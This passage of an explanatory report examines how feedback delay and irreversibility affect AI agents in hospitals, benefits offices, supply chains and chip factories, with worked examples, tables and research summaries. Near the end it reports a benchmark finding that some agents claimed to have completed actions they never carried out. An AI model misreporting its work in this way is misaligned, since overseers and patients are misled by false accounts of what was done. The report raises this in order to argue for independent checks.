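*R*ₙ⁰ is the regret of the same learning method without delay, Δᵢ is how much worse choice *i* is than the best one on average, and *G*ᵢ is the largest number of results outstanding for that choice. Delay adds regret, but the added amount does not keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions. The algorithm achieves this by repeating a choice until a result for it arrives and storing any surplus results for the learning method to use later.

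Suppose the hospital is choosing between two ways of sorting letters, one wrong 2% of the time and the other 1%. Then Δ is 0.01 for the worse method. With at most 36,000 results outstanding, the delay adds at most 360 misplaced patients to the bound, whether the agent runs for one year or ten.

The harder setting makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, so the best choice may keep changing. If *f*(*n*) is an upper bound on regret without delay, the bound with delay is

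E[*R*ₙ] ≤ (E[*G*] + 1) · *f*(*n* / (E[*G*] + 1)).

The algorithm behind this bound runs many copies of the learner and gives each copy a new case only after the result of its previous case has arrived. For many learning methods, *f* grows roughly with the square root of *n*, and delay then multiplies the bound by √(E[*G*] + 1). With 36,000 results outstanding, the factor is about 190.

These are upper limits, so the real loss may be lower. Joulani and colleagues believe that delay really does add to the loss in one case and multiply it in the other, but matching lower limits exist only when the learner finds out how every choice would have done. The first formula also assumes that a result's delay is unrelated to whether the result is good or bad. The insurer's disputed claims break that assumption, because they take longest to resolve and are most often wrong. The hospital's agent may not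 learn at all between versions, in which case the learner is the team that revises it.

Delay has a different effect when several systems learn at once, because each one changes the conditions for the others. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) studies learners that assume missing results will resemble the latest one received. For a fixed learning rate, the upper limit on each learner's regret includes a term that grows with the number of learners and with (*m* + 2)², where *m* is the delay. A lower learning rate shrinks that term but increases another.

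### People in the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that MIT developed in the 1960s, four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

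*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989, analysed games played by students and business executives. Holding a case of beer cost 50 cents a week, and failing to supply one cost $1. Customers ordered four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5 until play stopped at about week 36. Of 48 games, Sterman used the 11 with reliable records, which had 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so the sample probably makes the players look slightly better than they were.

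The teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with $204 for a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information but had its settings tuned to the game. Customers never ordered more than eight cases a week, but retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. This growth in order swings along a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

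To find the cause, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + *α*(target − stock − *β* × beer on order),

with zero as the minimum. Here *α* is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. On average *β* was only 0.34, so players mostly ordered as if beer on its way did not exist. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. The best settings were *α* = 1 and *β* = 1. A player who counts everything on order can safely make up the whole shortfall at once, just as the hospital staff can if they keep a list of recent changes.

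Two of the factories show how much *β* matters. One player tried to make up about two-thirds of the shortfall each week and ignored all the beer still being brewed. Weekly production at this factory reached 50 cases, and stock later climbed to 69. The other player tried to make up about a third of the shortfall each week and counted all the beer on its way. Orders from this factory's customer also rose to 50, but production varied less than those orders did.

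After the game, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw customer demand, they typically drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe it had barely changed. Players who think the swings come from outside will look for better forecasts rather than change how they order. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the effect persisted even when all players knew how likely each level of demand was.

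Fu and Gonzalez challenge the idea that people cannot learn to manage such systems. In their two experiments, players improved significantly with repeated practice. But players see how a whole game ended after about 90 minutes, while the hospital team would wait 90 days for the first results of each new attempt.

### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with agents running on the same language model. Customer orders rose from four to eight cases a week, as in Sterman's experiment, and each game lasted 25 weeks. They ran the game 30 times for each of three models, with the same customer orders and instructions every time. They also trained one model further and tested it again.

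| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on all four roles | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without extra help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below those of human teams, drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% below. These percentages do not quite match the costs in the table, since one implies a human average of about 5,900 and the other about 6,900, but both agents' costs are lower either way. With shared information and spending limits, the best agents' costs were 80% below the human teams'. But human teams are a weak benchmark, since the costs of Sterman's teams were ten times those of a simple rule. If the students played equally badly, the best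 agents' costs would still be twice the rule's.

The same agents could do well in one game and badly in the next. Across the 30 Qwen-3 4B games, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed, while the distributor's and factory's differed widely. The differences grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this pattern the agent bullwhip. It persisted even when customers ordered exactly four cases every week, so the agents must have created the variation themselves.

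Asking the model for an order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem came from the models' ordering strategies rather than from chance. They describe models overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer already on its way, much as Sterman's players did.

A spending limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues report the saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another, and they also report a 45% drop in the highest cost. The limit in their later tests was twice total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance.

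Giving agents more information helped only sometimes. Showing every agent the current customer orders reduced costs for all the models, by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. When agents also received five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with current orders alone. Data on stock and beer in transit gave little benefit and often made the swings larger. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that Croson and Donohue found that sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect among people.

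Training produced the largest improvement, but only when a single model learned from all four companies. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. When they instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. The most successful version still scored each order on the later costs of the company that placed it, so the improvement seems to have come from pooling the four companies' experience in one model. Independent businesses may be unwilling to share their experience in this way.

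A real supply chain is also unlikely to use the same model at every stage. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a different version of the game, in which one agent deals with three partners that follow fixed formulas. Customer demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in week 2, orders take a week to reach the supplier, and deliveries take two more. The fixed formulas make it easier to tell the agent's mistakes from its partners', but this version doesn't test how several agents can amplify one another's mistakes.

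### Can a capable agent allow for the delay?

An agent that understands delay could count the corrections already under way, wait for their results and ignore small changes, instead of responding to every report. Sterman's tuned rule shows that this can work with very little intelligence.

Long and colleagues' results partly support the idea. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, a newer model with stronger reasoning, cut total costs by 70%. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had lower and steadier costs after training with the delays. None of the three models they compared most closely was among the most capable available in 2026, and stronger ones might need less training. But an agent has to allow for delay every time. Before training, these agents did so only in some of their games, and a company that checked only the average cost would miss that inconsistency.

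The agents also had advantages that a hospital's agent would lack. The beer they ordered eventually arrived, and they saw their costs every week. Qwen-3 4B could train on thousands of simulated weeks because the rules of the game were known and fixed. An agent sorting referrals may have no record of how a change to its instructions affected results, and another organisation may have changed something in the meantime.

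The hospital's agent could not work out which 720 patients are in the wrong queue, even if it reasoned perfectly about the delay. It could avoid over-correcting by leaving its settings alone for 90 days after a change, but it would make another 36,000 unverified decisions in that time. To reduce that number, the hospital would have to give it fewer referrals or find out sooner what happened to the patients.

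## Which mistakes cannot be undone, and what should an agent do about them?

On day 90, staff at the invented hospital can move the woman with the tumour to the urgent queue in seconds. That corrects the booking record, but the tumour has had 76 more days to grow than if a specialist had seen her on day 14. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, separates these two kinds of change. An agent's own context and beliefs can always be restored to an earlier version, because they are only data, but its changes to the world can be only partly reversed.

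### What makes a mistake permanent

Some mistakes are physically irreversible. If a factory's agent sets a cutting tool a millimetre too deep, nobody can put the metal back, although the factory can scrap the part and make another. Others are legally irreversible. If a benefits agent posts a refusal to an old address, the claimant may miss the appeal deadline. The office may later agree that she was right but have no power to reopen the case.

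Information is hard to take back too. Suppose a city's agent answers a public-records request and fails to black out the address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The city can take the file down, but anyone who has read it may still know the address. Other mistakes become permanent only because time passes. Doctors can usually give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke only within about 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, so a stroke patient whom an agent leaves in the wrong queue for five hours will usually miss the treatment.

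Many mistakes can be only partly undone. A government can refund money it wrongly took, as Australia's did after its Robodebt scheme, but a refund does not give a family back the flat it lost when it could not pay the rent.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have a full record of how things were before. Whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The over-cut part, the missed appeal and the published address each break at least one of these conditions. The stroke patient's place in the queue can meet all three, since the hospital knows where she was, can move her, and has told nobody outside. Yet moving her back after five hours would restore the queue entry exactly without helping her.

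### The reversal window

The reversal window is the time during which someone can still undo an action at acceptable cost. Let *R* be its length, Δ the feedback delay and *a* the time it takes to carry out the repair. Staff can repair a mistake only if

Δ + *a* ≤ *R*.

For the woman with the tumour, *R* is about 14 days and Δ is 90, so the repair comes far too late. If the hospital had received her blood result on day 2 and taken three days to find an urgent appointment, the repair would have taken five days in total, with nine to spare. In practice, such a window rarely closes on a particular day. A patient moved to an urgent appointment in the third week has missed the target but is still much better off than one moved on day 90.

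The repair time *a* depends on how many mistakes are found at once. The hospital has about 720 misplaced patients at any time. Suppose an audit finds all of them on one morning and the hospital can create 40 extra urgent appointments a day. Clearing the list would take 18 days, longer than the whole window, so some patients would be seen too late even if the agent had misplaced them the day before. A human clerk's occasional mistakes would seldom overwhelm the clinic in this way.

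Other people can also make a mistake impossible to undo safely by building on it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the colleague's work in every trial. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's paragraph. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created put the database back exactly as it was, but destroyed a row that someone else had added since. The researchers designed these small tests to expose such failures, so the results don't show how common the failures are. The hospital would have the same problem if it cancelled an operation by mistake and gave the slot to somebody else, because it could restore the first booking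 only by taking the slot away from the second patient.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile when an action is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that in some important cases, though not all, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits. In those cases, an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year.

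Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Acting now is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

That is more than nothing, so an agent that compared acting only with never acting would go ahead. But suppose that, at a cost of 1, it can first learn which case it is in. It then acts only in the good case, and its average result is

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

Learning first is the better choice as long as it costs less than 6.

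Now suppose the agent can fully undo the action once it knows about the error, which reduces the loss from 30 to 4. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. This is slightly better than giving up 1 to learn first, so the agent should act now and correct any error later.

That result depends on hearing about the error in time. If *q* is the chance that someone finds and reverses an error within the reversal window, acting now is worth

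0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × [4*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 5.2*q*.

This exceeds 7 only when *q* is above 96%, so an undo button that works nine times out of ten is not good enough here. The referral agent's feedback arrives 76 days after the window closes, so its *q* is zero and the undo button adds nothing.

The calculation assumes that someone knows the probabilities, that gains and losses can be measured on one scale, that the average is what matters, and that the check is always right. If the check missed a quarter of the bad cases, the value of learning first would fall from 7 to 5.5, which is still well above 2. A more serious assumption is that waiting produces information. A benefits office that delays a refusal learns nothing from the delay unless it uses the time to look for evidence.

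Economists have found exceptions to the case for holding back when a choice is a matter of degree, such as how much land to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case holds more widely than people had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Most of an agent's decisions are simpler yes-or-no choices, such as whether to send a letter.

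### When waiting does harm

The same calculation can include the harm to patients who get worse while the hospital gathers evidence. Suppose each day of waiting adds 0.1 in harm, and having somebody read the result adds 1. The total for a two-day wait for a blood test is then 1.2, well below the limit of 6, so the test is easily worth it. A 90-day wait for a specialist's opinion adds 9 in harm alone, so it would be better to act on what the hospital already knows. With these numbers, the break-even wait is 50 days.

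Waiting can do harm that cannot be undone, so "when in doubt, wait" is a poor rule for an agent that handles referrals or benefits claims. The referral agent's mistakes all make people wait. A benefits office that holds every claim until it is certain leaves people without money they are entitled to, and back pay months later doesn't undo the weeks they went without food.

A better approach is to look for a step that leaves both options open. The hospital could hold an urgent appointment for each patient it is unsure about until the blood result arrives on day 2, then release the appointments it doesn't need. The benefits office could start paying a doubtful claim and check it within the month. Recovering an overpayment from someone who has already spent it can also do harm, but a few weeks of overpayment is a smaller mistake, and easier to repair, than a few months without income.

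### Cancelling an operation step by step

Database engineers have a standard way of handling long jobs that fail halfway, called a saga. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed it for transactions that run so long that they block shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, each with a compensating transaction to make up for it. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating steps run to amend what was done. If the fourth step fails, for example, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Other users can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes, which makes sagas fast but hard to reverse cleanly.

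Suppose an agent books a hip replacement. Over two weeks it reserves an operating theatre, orders the implant, sends the patient's diagnosis to her insurer for approval, and tells her to stop taking her blood-thinning tablets. A heart test then shows that surgery would be too dangerous, so the agent cancels everything in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating step | What the compensation leaves behind |
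|---|---|---|
| Reserve the theatre | Release it | Another patient who wanted that day has accepted a later date |
| Order the implant | Return it | The supplier charges a restocking fee |
| Send the diagnosis to the insurer | Withdraw the request | The insurer has read the diagnosis |
| Tell the patient to stop her tablets | Tell her to start again | She has spent several days at higher risk of a clot, and may have had a stroke |

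Every compensating step can succeed, and the hospital's records can be correct, while the patient is in intensive care. However, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* allows compensation to range from a plain undo to steps designed for one application. For the tablets, a well-designed compensating step would include both the instruction to start again and a nurse's phone call that day to ask about symptoms. The hospital could also have avoided most of the problem by putting the heart test first and the instruction about tablets last.

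A compensating step can fail like any other. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such a step needs its own permissions and depends on other systems. The paper also warns that an error message does not prove that an action failed. If the theatre-booking system times out after making the reservation, an agent that tries again may reserve two theatres and later release only one.

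### Undo for language-model agents

There is still little research on undo for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works had any way to roll back. Those 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact, and even fewer could reverse something outside the agent, such as a payment.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to language-model agents that plan a task together. It keeps the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, so that another agent can compensate for the step long afterwards. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies on a language model, which can make mistakes, to work out the compensating steps. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to reconstruct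 what happened and runs compensating actions in reverse order, such as cancelling a flight. On complex problems in two simulated benchmarks, RAC was at least 1.5 times better than methods based on a language model, both in time and in the amount of text the model processed.

RAC first looks for a compensating action that a developer has specified, but it too asks a language model if it finds none. If it still has no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. That assumption would be dangerous in a hospital, where the tool that posts letters to patients has no undo. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unfamiliar tool as irreversible unless a trusted description indicates otherwise.

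Other developers delay risky actions. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Cordon, which puts an agent's external actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole task. This suits emails, which nobody can unsend, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. But an outbox helps only if information that could expose the mistake arrives during the hold. Holding the referral agent's decisions for a minute would achieve nothing, but holding them until the blood results came back might catch many of the errors.

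RAC has a similar limitation, because its rollback starts only when a tool reports an error or a check of the tool's output finds one. The hospital's booking software sends the same confirmation for right and wrong decisions, so a wrong decision would never start the rollback.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. It judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way.

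Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications from the context of each call. Staff compared the classifications with internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the customers' data. They found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. They also could not always tell real actions from tests.

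The 0.8% is probably too low for slow processes such as those in hospitals and benefits offices. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit a file dozens of times in one task, and each edit counts separately. The figure is also per call, not per task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one. Finally, Claude judged each call on its own. A call that puts a patient in the routine queue changes one field in a database, which looks easy to reverse, because nothing in the call shows that the hospital won't learn of a mistake for 90 days.

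Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They did not look at how often agents used these tools.

| Class | Meaning | Share of the 536 tools | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% | Act alone |
| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
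| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | 3.4% | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 21.5% | Never act alone |

The 21.5% is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because agents spend most of their time reading and editing, and seldom use the tools that do lasting damage. But the classifications are uncertain. The two researchers drafted them with AI assistance, and then one of them, Sufi, reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings he settled on, only 75 matched the original and 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools originally put in class R1, but he put only two tools in that class. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who would have to repair it,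 which are hard to judge from a tool's description. An independent second reviewer would have made the exercise much more informative.

An agent can also ask permission too often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did ordinary tasks. The rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person for permission about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, an agent with 400 cases a day would make about 630 requests a day, and a busy nurse might soon approve them without reading them.

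### When to let an agent act alone

Decisions about what an agent may do must take into account how serious an error would be and how long feedback takes, as well as whether the action can be reversed. A wrong queue entry, for example, is easy to change but can lead to a patient's death, while a thank-you email is irreversible but almost always harmless. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace a judgement of how serious an error would be.

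The earlier calculation can become a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *C* the cost of an error that nobody repairs in time, and *u* the cost of one that somebody does. As before, *q* is the share of errors that staff find and reverse within the window. The expected loss from letting the agent act alone is

*L* = *p* × [*qu* + (1 − *q*)*C*].

If Δ + *a* is longer than the reversal window, *q* is zero, even if the software has an undo function. The agent may act alone if *L* is less than the cost of a check plus any harm from the delay. Otherwise, someone should check the decision before the reversal window closes.

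The table applies the rule to three actions, using invented figures. The 2.5% for referrals comes from assuming that the agent puts 320 of its 400 daily patients in the routine queue, eight of them wrongly.

| | Lengthen a green light by 10 seconds | Put a patient in the routine queue | Stop a benefit payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cost if nobody repairs it in time | $500 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
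| Cost if somebody does | $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Feedback delay plus repair time | 10 minutes | 93 days | 120 days |
| Reversal window | 1 hour | 14 days | 10 days |
| Expected loss per action | $0.50 | $500 | $200 |
| Cost of a check | $20 | $10 | $70 |

The traffic agent can change the lights by itself. It is wrong more often than the other two, but road sensors detect a growing queue within minutes, and the next change of the lights can correct the mistake.

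The referral agent's work needs a check, but the patient doesn't have to wait for it. The agent can put her in a queue at once, and a nurse can read the letter alongside the blood result on day 2, well within the 14-day window. The hospital doesn't need a precise error rate to justify the check. A $10 check is worthwhile if it prevents a $20,000 loss more than once in 2,000 cases, so the hospital would have to be very sure of its agent to skip it. But if a nurse has to read all 320 letters, the agent saves much less work than the hospital may have hoped.

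A caseworker should check the decision before the agent stops a benefit payment. The claimant's rent is due in ten days and an appeal takes four months, so the family may lose its home before the office learns that it was wrong. The check costs $70, of which $30 is for a caseworker's phone call and $40 is for two more days of payments while the caseworker makes it. The case for checking depends on counting the family's losses. If the office counted only the $50 it spends on arranging back pay, the expected loss would be $2.50, less than the cost of the check, and the same rule would let the agent stop the payment alone.

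## How can a long process be divided into parts that can be checked early?

The nurse who reads the referral letter alongside the blood result on day 2 can tell whether the routine queue is appropriate for someone with severe anaemia, even though she cannot tell whether the patient has a tumour. Her check completes a sub-loop, a part of a longer process whose own result someone can check soon after the action. Most long processes have several places for such a check, though people may have to look for them.

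### A procedure, applied to the referral

1. Map every step and every handover, including those in other organisations. Staff can describe them, and event logs can show where the descriptions are wrong.
2. For each step, find something that should be true within days if the step went well.
3. Give each of these a test and one owner, a named person who can see the evidence and has the authority to correct the case.
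4. Keep measuring one final outcome, however late it arrives, because every early test can pass while patients do badly.

Much of the work of dividing medical referrals into steps has already been done. IHI/NPSF's *Closing the Loop* (2017), a guide from two US patient-safety organisations, divides a referral into nine steps, from the family doctor ordering it to the same doctor explaining the specialist's plan to the patient. The project used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong at each step and estimates how often it would happen, how serious it would be and how likely anyone is to notice. One ordinary failure is that nobody may know whether the doctor, the specialist or the patient is supposed to book the appointment. The guide cites one study in which only half of specialist referrals were completed, and another, from 2000, in which a quarter of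 family doctors had heard nothing four weeks after the specialist saw the patient. Both studies are old, and electronic records have spread since.

IHI/NPSF often make two or three groups responsible for the same recommendation, such as managers, clinicians and software suppliers, so each may assume that another is dealing with it. MGMA, the US association of medical practice managers, is more specific. It makes the doctor who ordered the referral responsible for reading the specialist's findings and recommends a tracking list that prompts staff to chase any report not received within 14 to 21 days.

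The invented hospital could use the following checks.

| Step | When | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor sends a letter | Day 0 | The letter gives symptoms, urgency and any tests still in progress | Hospital referral clerk |
| The agent chooses a queue | Day 2 | The queue fits both the letter and the blood result | Triage nurse |
| The hospital tells the doctor which queue | Day 3 | The doctor has seen the queue and agrees with it | Family doctor |
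| The hospital books an appointment | Day 5 | The clinic's calendar shows a date within the target | Booking supervisor |
| The specialist reports back | 14 days after the appointment | The doctor has read the report | Family doctor |
| Final outcome | Day 90 and later | Few patients with a serious illness waited more than two weeks | Head of clinical quality |

Three of these checks might have helped the woman with the tumour. The clerk would have noticed that the letter didn't mention the blood test, the nurse would have seen the result, and the doctor would have learned on day 3 that a patient with severe anaemia was in the routine queue. All three fall well within the 14-day reversal window.

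Even an imperfect check leaves far fewer patients in the wrong queue. If the nurse finds six of the eight misplaced patients each day, those six spend two days in the wrong queue and the other two spend 90. At any time, about 12 + 180 = 192 patients are in the wrong queue, compared with 720 without the check. The hospital still has to wait for the final outcomes, but the error rate among decisions the nurse has checked falls from 2% to 0.5%.

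The booking test uses the clinic's calendar because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that an agent's record of its work may leave out evidence about the final state, so a checker who reads only the record can judge only what the agent wrote down. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, some agents claimed to have completed actions they had never carried out. Most of these cases involved two Qwen models, but stronger agents also sometimes failed to verify what their tools returned. Checking the calendar would reveal that a made-up booking was missing.

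### Adjusting a machine between runs

Chip factories rely on early checks because chips take so long to make. A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that machines coat, etch and clean many times. A wafer goes through up to 1,400 steps, according to EMSNow, a trade publication. Manufacturing takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, according to ECIA, the US trade association for electronic components. If a factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day took 12 weeks to discover that one machine was coating wafers too thickly, 84,000 wafers could have the same fault.

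Engineers instead measure some wafers soon after a step and adjust the machine's settings before the next run. They call this run-to-run control. The usual method keeps a running estimate of how far the machine has shifted, giving more weight to recent measurements. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, write the update as

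*â*ₜ₊₁ = *ω*(*Y*ₜ − *bu*ₜ) + (1 − *ω*)*â*ₜ,

where *Y*ₜ is the measurement from run *t*, *u*ₜ is the setting, *b* is how much the engineers think one unit of the setting changes the result, and *â*ₜ is the estimated shift. The weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the estimate follows new measurements. To hit a target *T*, the controller then chooses

*u*ₜ = (*T* − *â*ₜ)/*b*.

For example, a machine that adds 2 nanometres of film per second normally runs for 50 seconds to reach its target of 100 nanometres. After maintenance, it starts adding 10 nanometres too many on every run. Here, *ω* is 0.5.

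With immediate measurement, run 1 gives a thickness of 110. The estimated shift becomes 0.5 × (110 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the controller shortens the next run to (100 − 5)/2 = 47.5 seconds. Run 2 then gives 105. The estimate becomes 0.5 × (105 − 95) + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the time falls to 46.25 seconds. Run 3 gives 102.5, the estimate rises to 8.75, and the time falls to about 45.6 seconds.

With a two-run lag, the controller still has only pre-maintenance measurements after runs 1 and 2, so it keeps the time at 50 seconds. The thickness from run 1 arrives after run 3. The controller then raises the estimate to 5, and run 4 is the first run it shortens.

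| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness with immediate measurement | 110 | 105 | 102.5 | 101.3 | 100.6 | 100.3 |
| Thickness with a two-run lag | 110 | 110 | 110 | 105 | 102.5 | 101.3 |

The lag adds two runs at the full error, but it doesn't cause the widening swings that staff could produce in the hospital's urgent clinic. When the controller subtracts *bu*, it uses the setting from the same run as the measurement, so it doesn't count an old error as a new one. Hospital staff who keep a list of their recent corrections do much the same thing.

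This works only if *b* is roughly right. Ai and colleagues derive a stability condition under which, with *ω* at 0.5, the machine can respond up to 4 times as strongly as the engineers think if measurement is immediate, but only about 2.6 times as strongly if it lags by two runs. A lag also increases the error when the machine keeps drifting as its parts wear. If wear adds 1 nanometre to the film's thickness with each run, the thickness settles at 2 nanometres above the target with immediate measurement and 4 with the lag.

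### Predicting a measurement from sensors

*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) explains that measuring every wafer after every step would take too much time and equipment. But the machines record temperature, pressure and gas flow throughout each run. Virtual metrology uses a model trained on wafers that have both sensor readings and measurements to predict the measurements of other wafers from their sensor readings alone.

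*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how such predictions hold up over time. The team, which includes researchers from Samsung Electronics, used two sets of production data from an etching process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. The models predicted the size of a tiny feature on each wafer. The researchers trained them on the earliest 25% of wafers and kept the latest 60% for a final test.

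The paper's own method, GRAPE, combines a fixed model with two small corrections that it updates after every wafer. One changes the weight of particular sensor readings. The other keeps a running average of recent errors for each machine and chamber and adds it to the next prediction. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. It also gives *R*² in brackets, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

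| Method | Set 1, earlier test | Set 1, final test | Set 2, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, trained once | 0.171 (0.13) | 1.297 (−0.60) | 1.138 (−0.61) |
| AdaOTP, an earlier method that keeps learning | 0.179 (0.04) | 0.231 (0.95) | 0.815 (0.15) |
| GRAPE | 0.165 (0.19) | 0.210 (0.96) | 0.796 (0.21) |
| GRAPE without the running average | 0.172 (0.12) | 1.233 (−0.44) | 1.131 (−0.59) |

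The model that stopped learning became useless when conditions changed. GRAPE handled the change, but its *R*² of 0.96 on the first set makes it look more accurate than it was. Its typical error was larger in the final test than in the earlier one, even though *R*² rose from 0.19 to 0.96. *R*² rose because the wafers varied much more in the final period, which included a sudden jump, and a model that follows a large jump gets most of the variation right. On the second set, GRAPE explained only about a fifth of the variation. The published errors have no physical units, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the predictions are accurate enough to control a machine.

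The bottom row shows that GRAPE depended heavily on its running average of recent errors, which it can calculate only from real measurements. In the experiment, each wafer's true value became available as soon as the model had predicted it. Factories use virtual metrology because many measurements arrive late or never, so GRAPE might do worse in normal production. A hospital that predicted diagnoses from early test results would likewise need a steady supply of real diagnoses to keep its predictions accurate.

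### When can an early measurement replace a late outcome?

Film thickness is a proxy measure too, since the factory's customers want chips that work. Statisticians call a proxy that can replace a late outcome a surrogate. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a demanding criterion for one. Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received must tell you nothing more about the outcome. With *A* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome,

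P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining several into a surrogate index, which is the late outcome that past records would lead you to expect from the early measurements and the person's other characteristics. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind it. In plain words:

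- Apart from characteristics on record, only chance decides who gets the new treatment.
- The early measurements and those characteristics capture everything the treatment does to the late outcome.
- Early measurements predict the late outcome as well now as they did in the past records.

Suppose the hospital tries a new version of its agent on a random half of its referrals. Instead of waiting 90 days, staff use an early warning sign, which is a patient in the routine queue on day 2 with an abnormal blood result. In past records, 30% of patients with this sign turned out to need an urgent appointment that they had not been given, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The sign appears in 5% of referrals under the old version and 3% under the new one. The expected error rates are

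old: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2.0%

new: 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 0.5% ≈ 1.4%.

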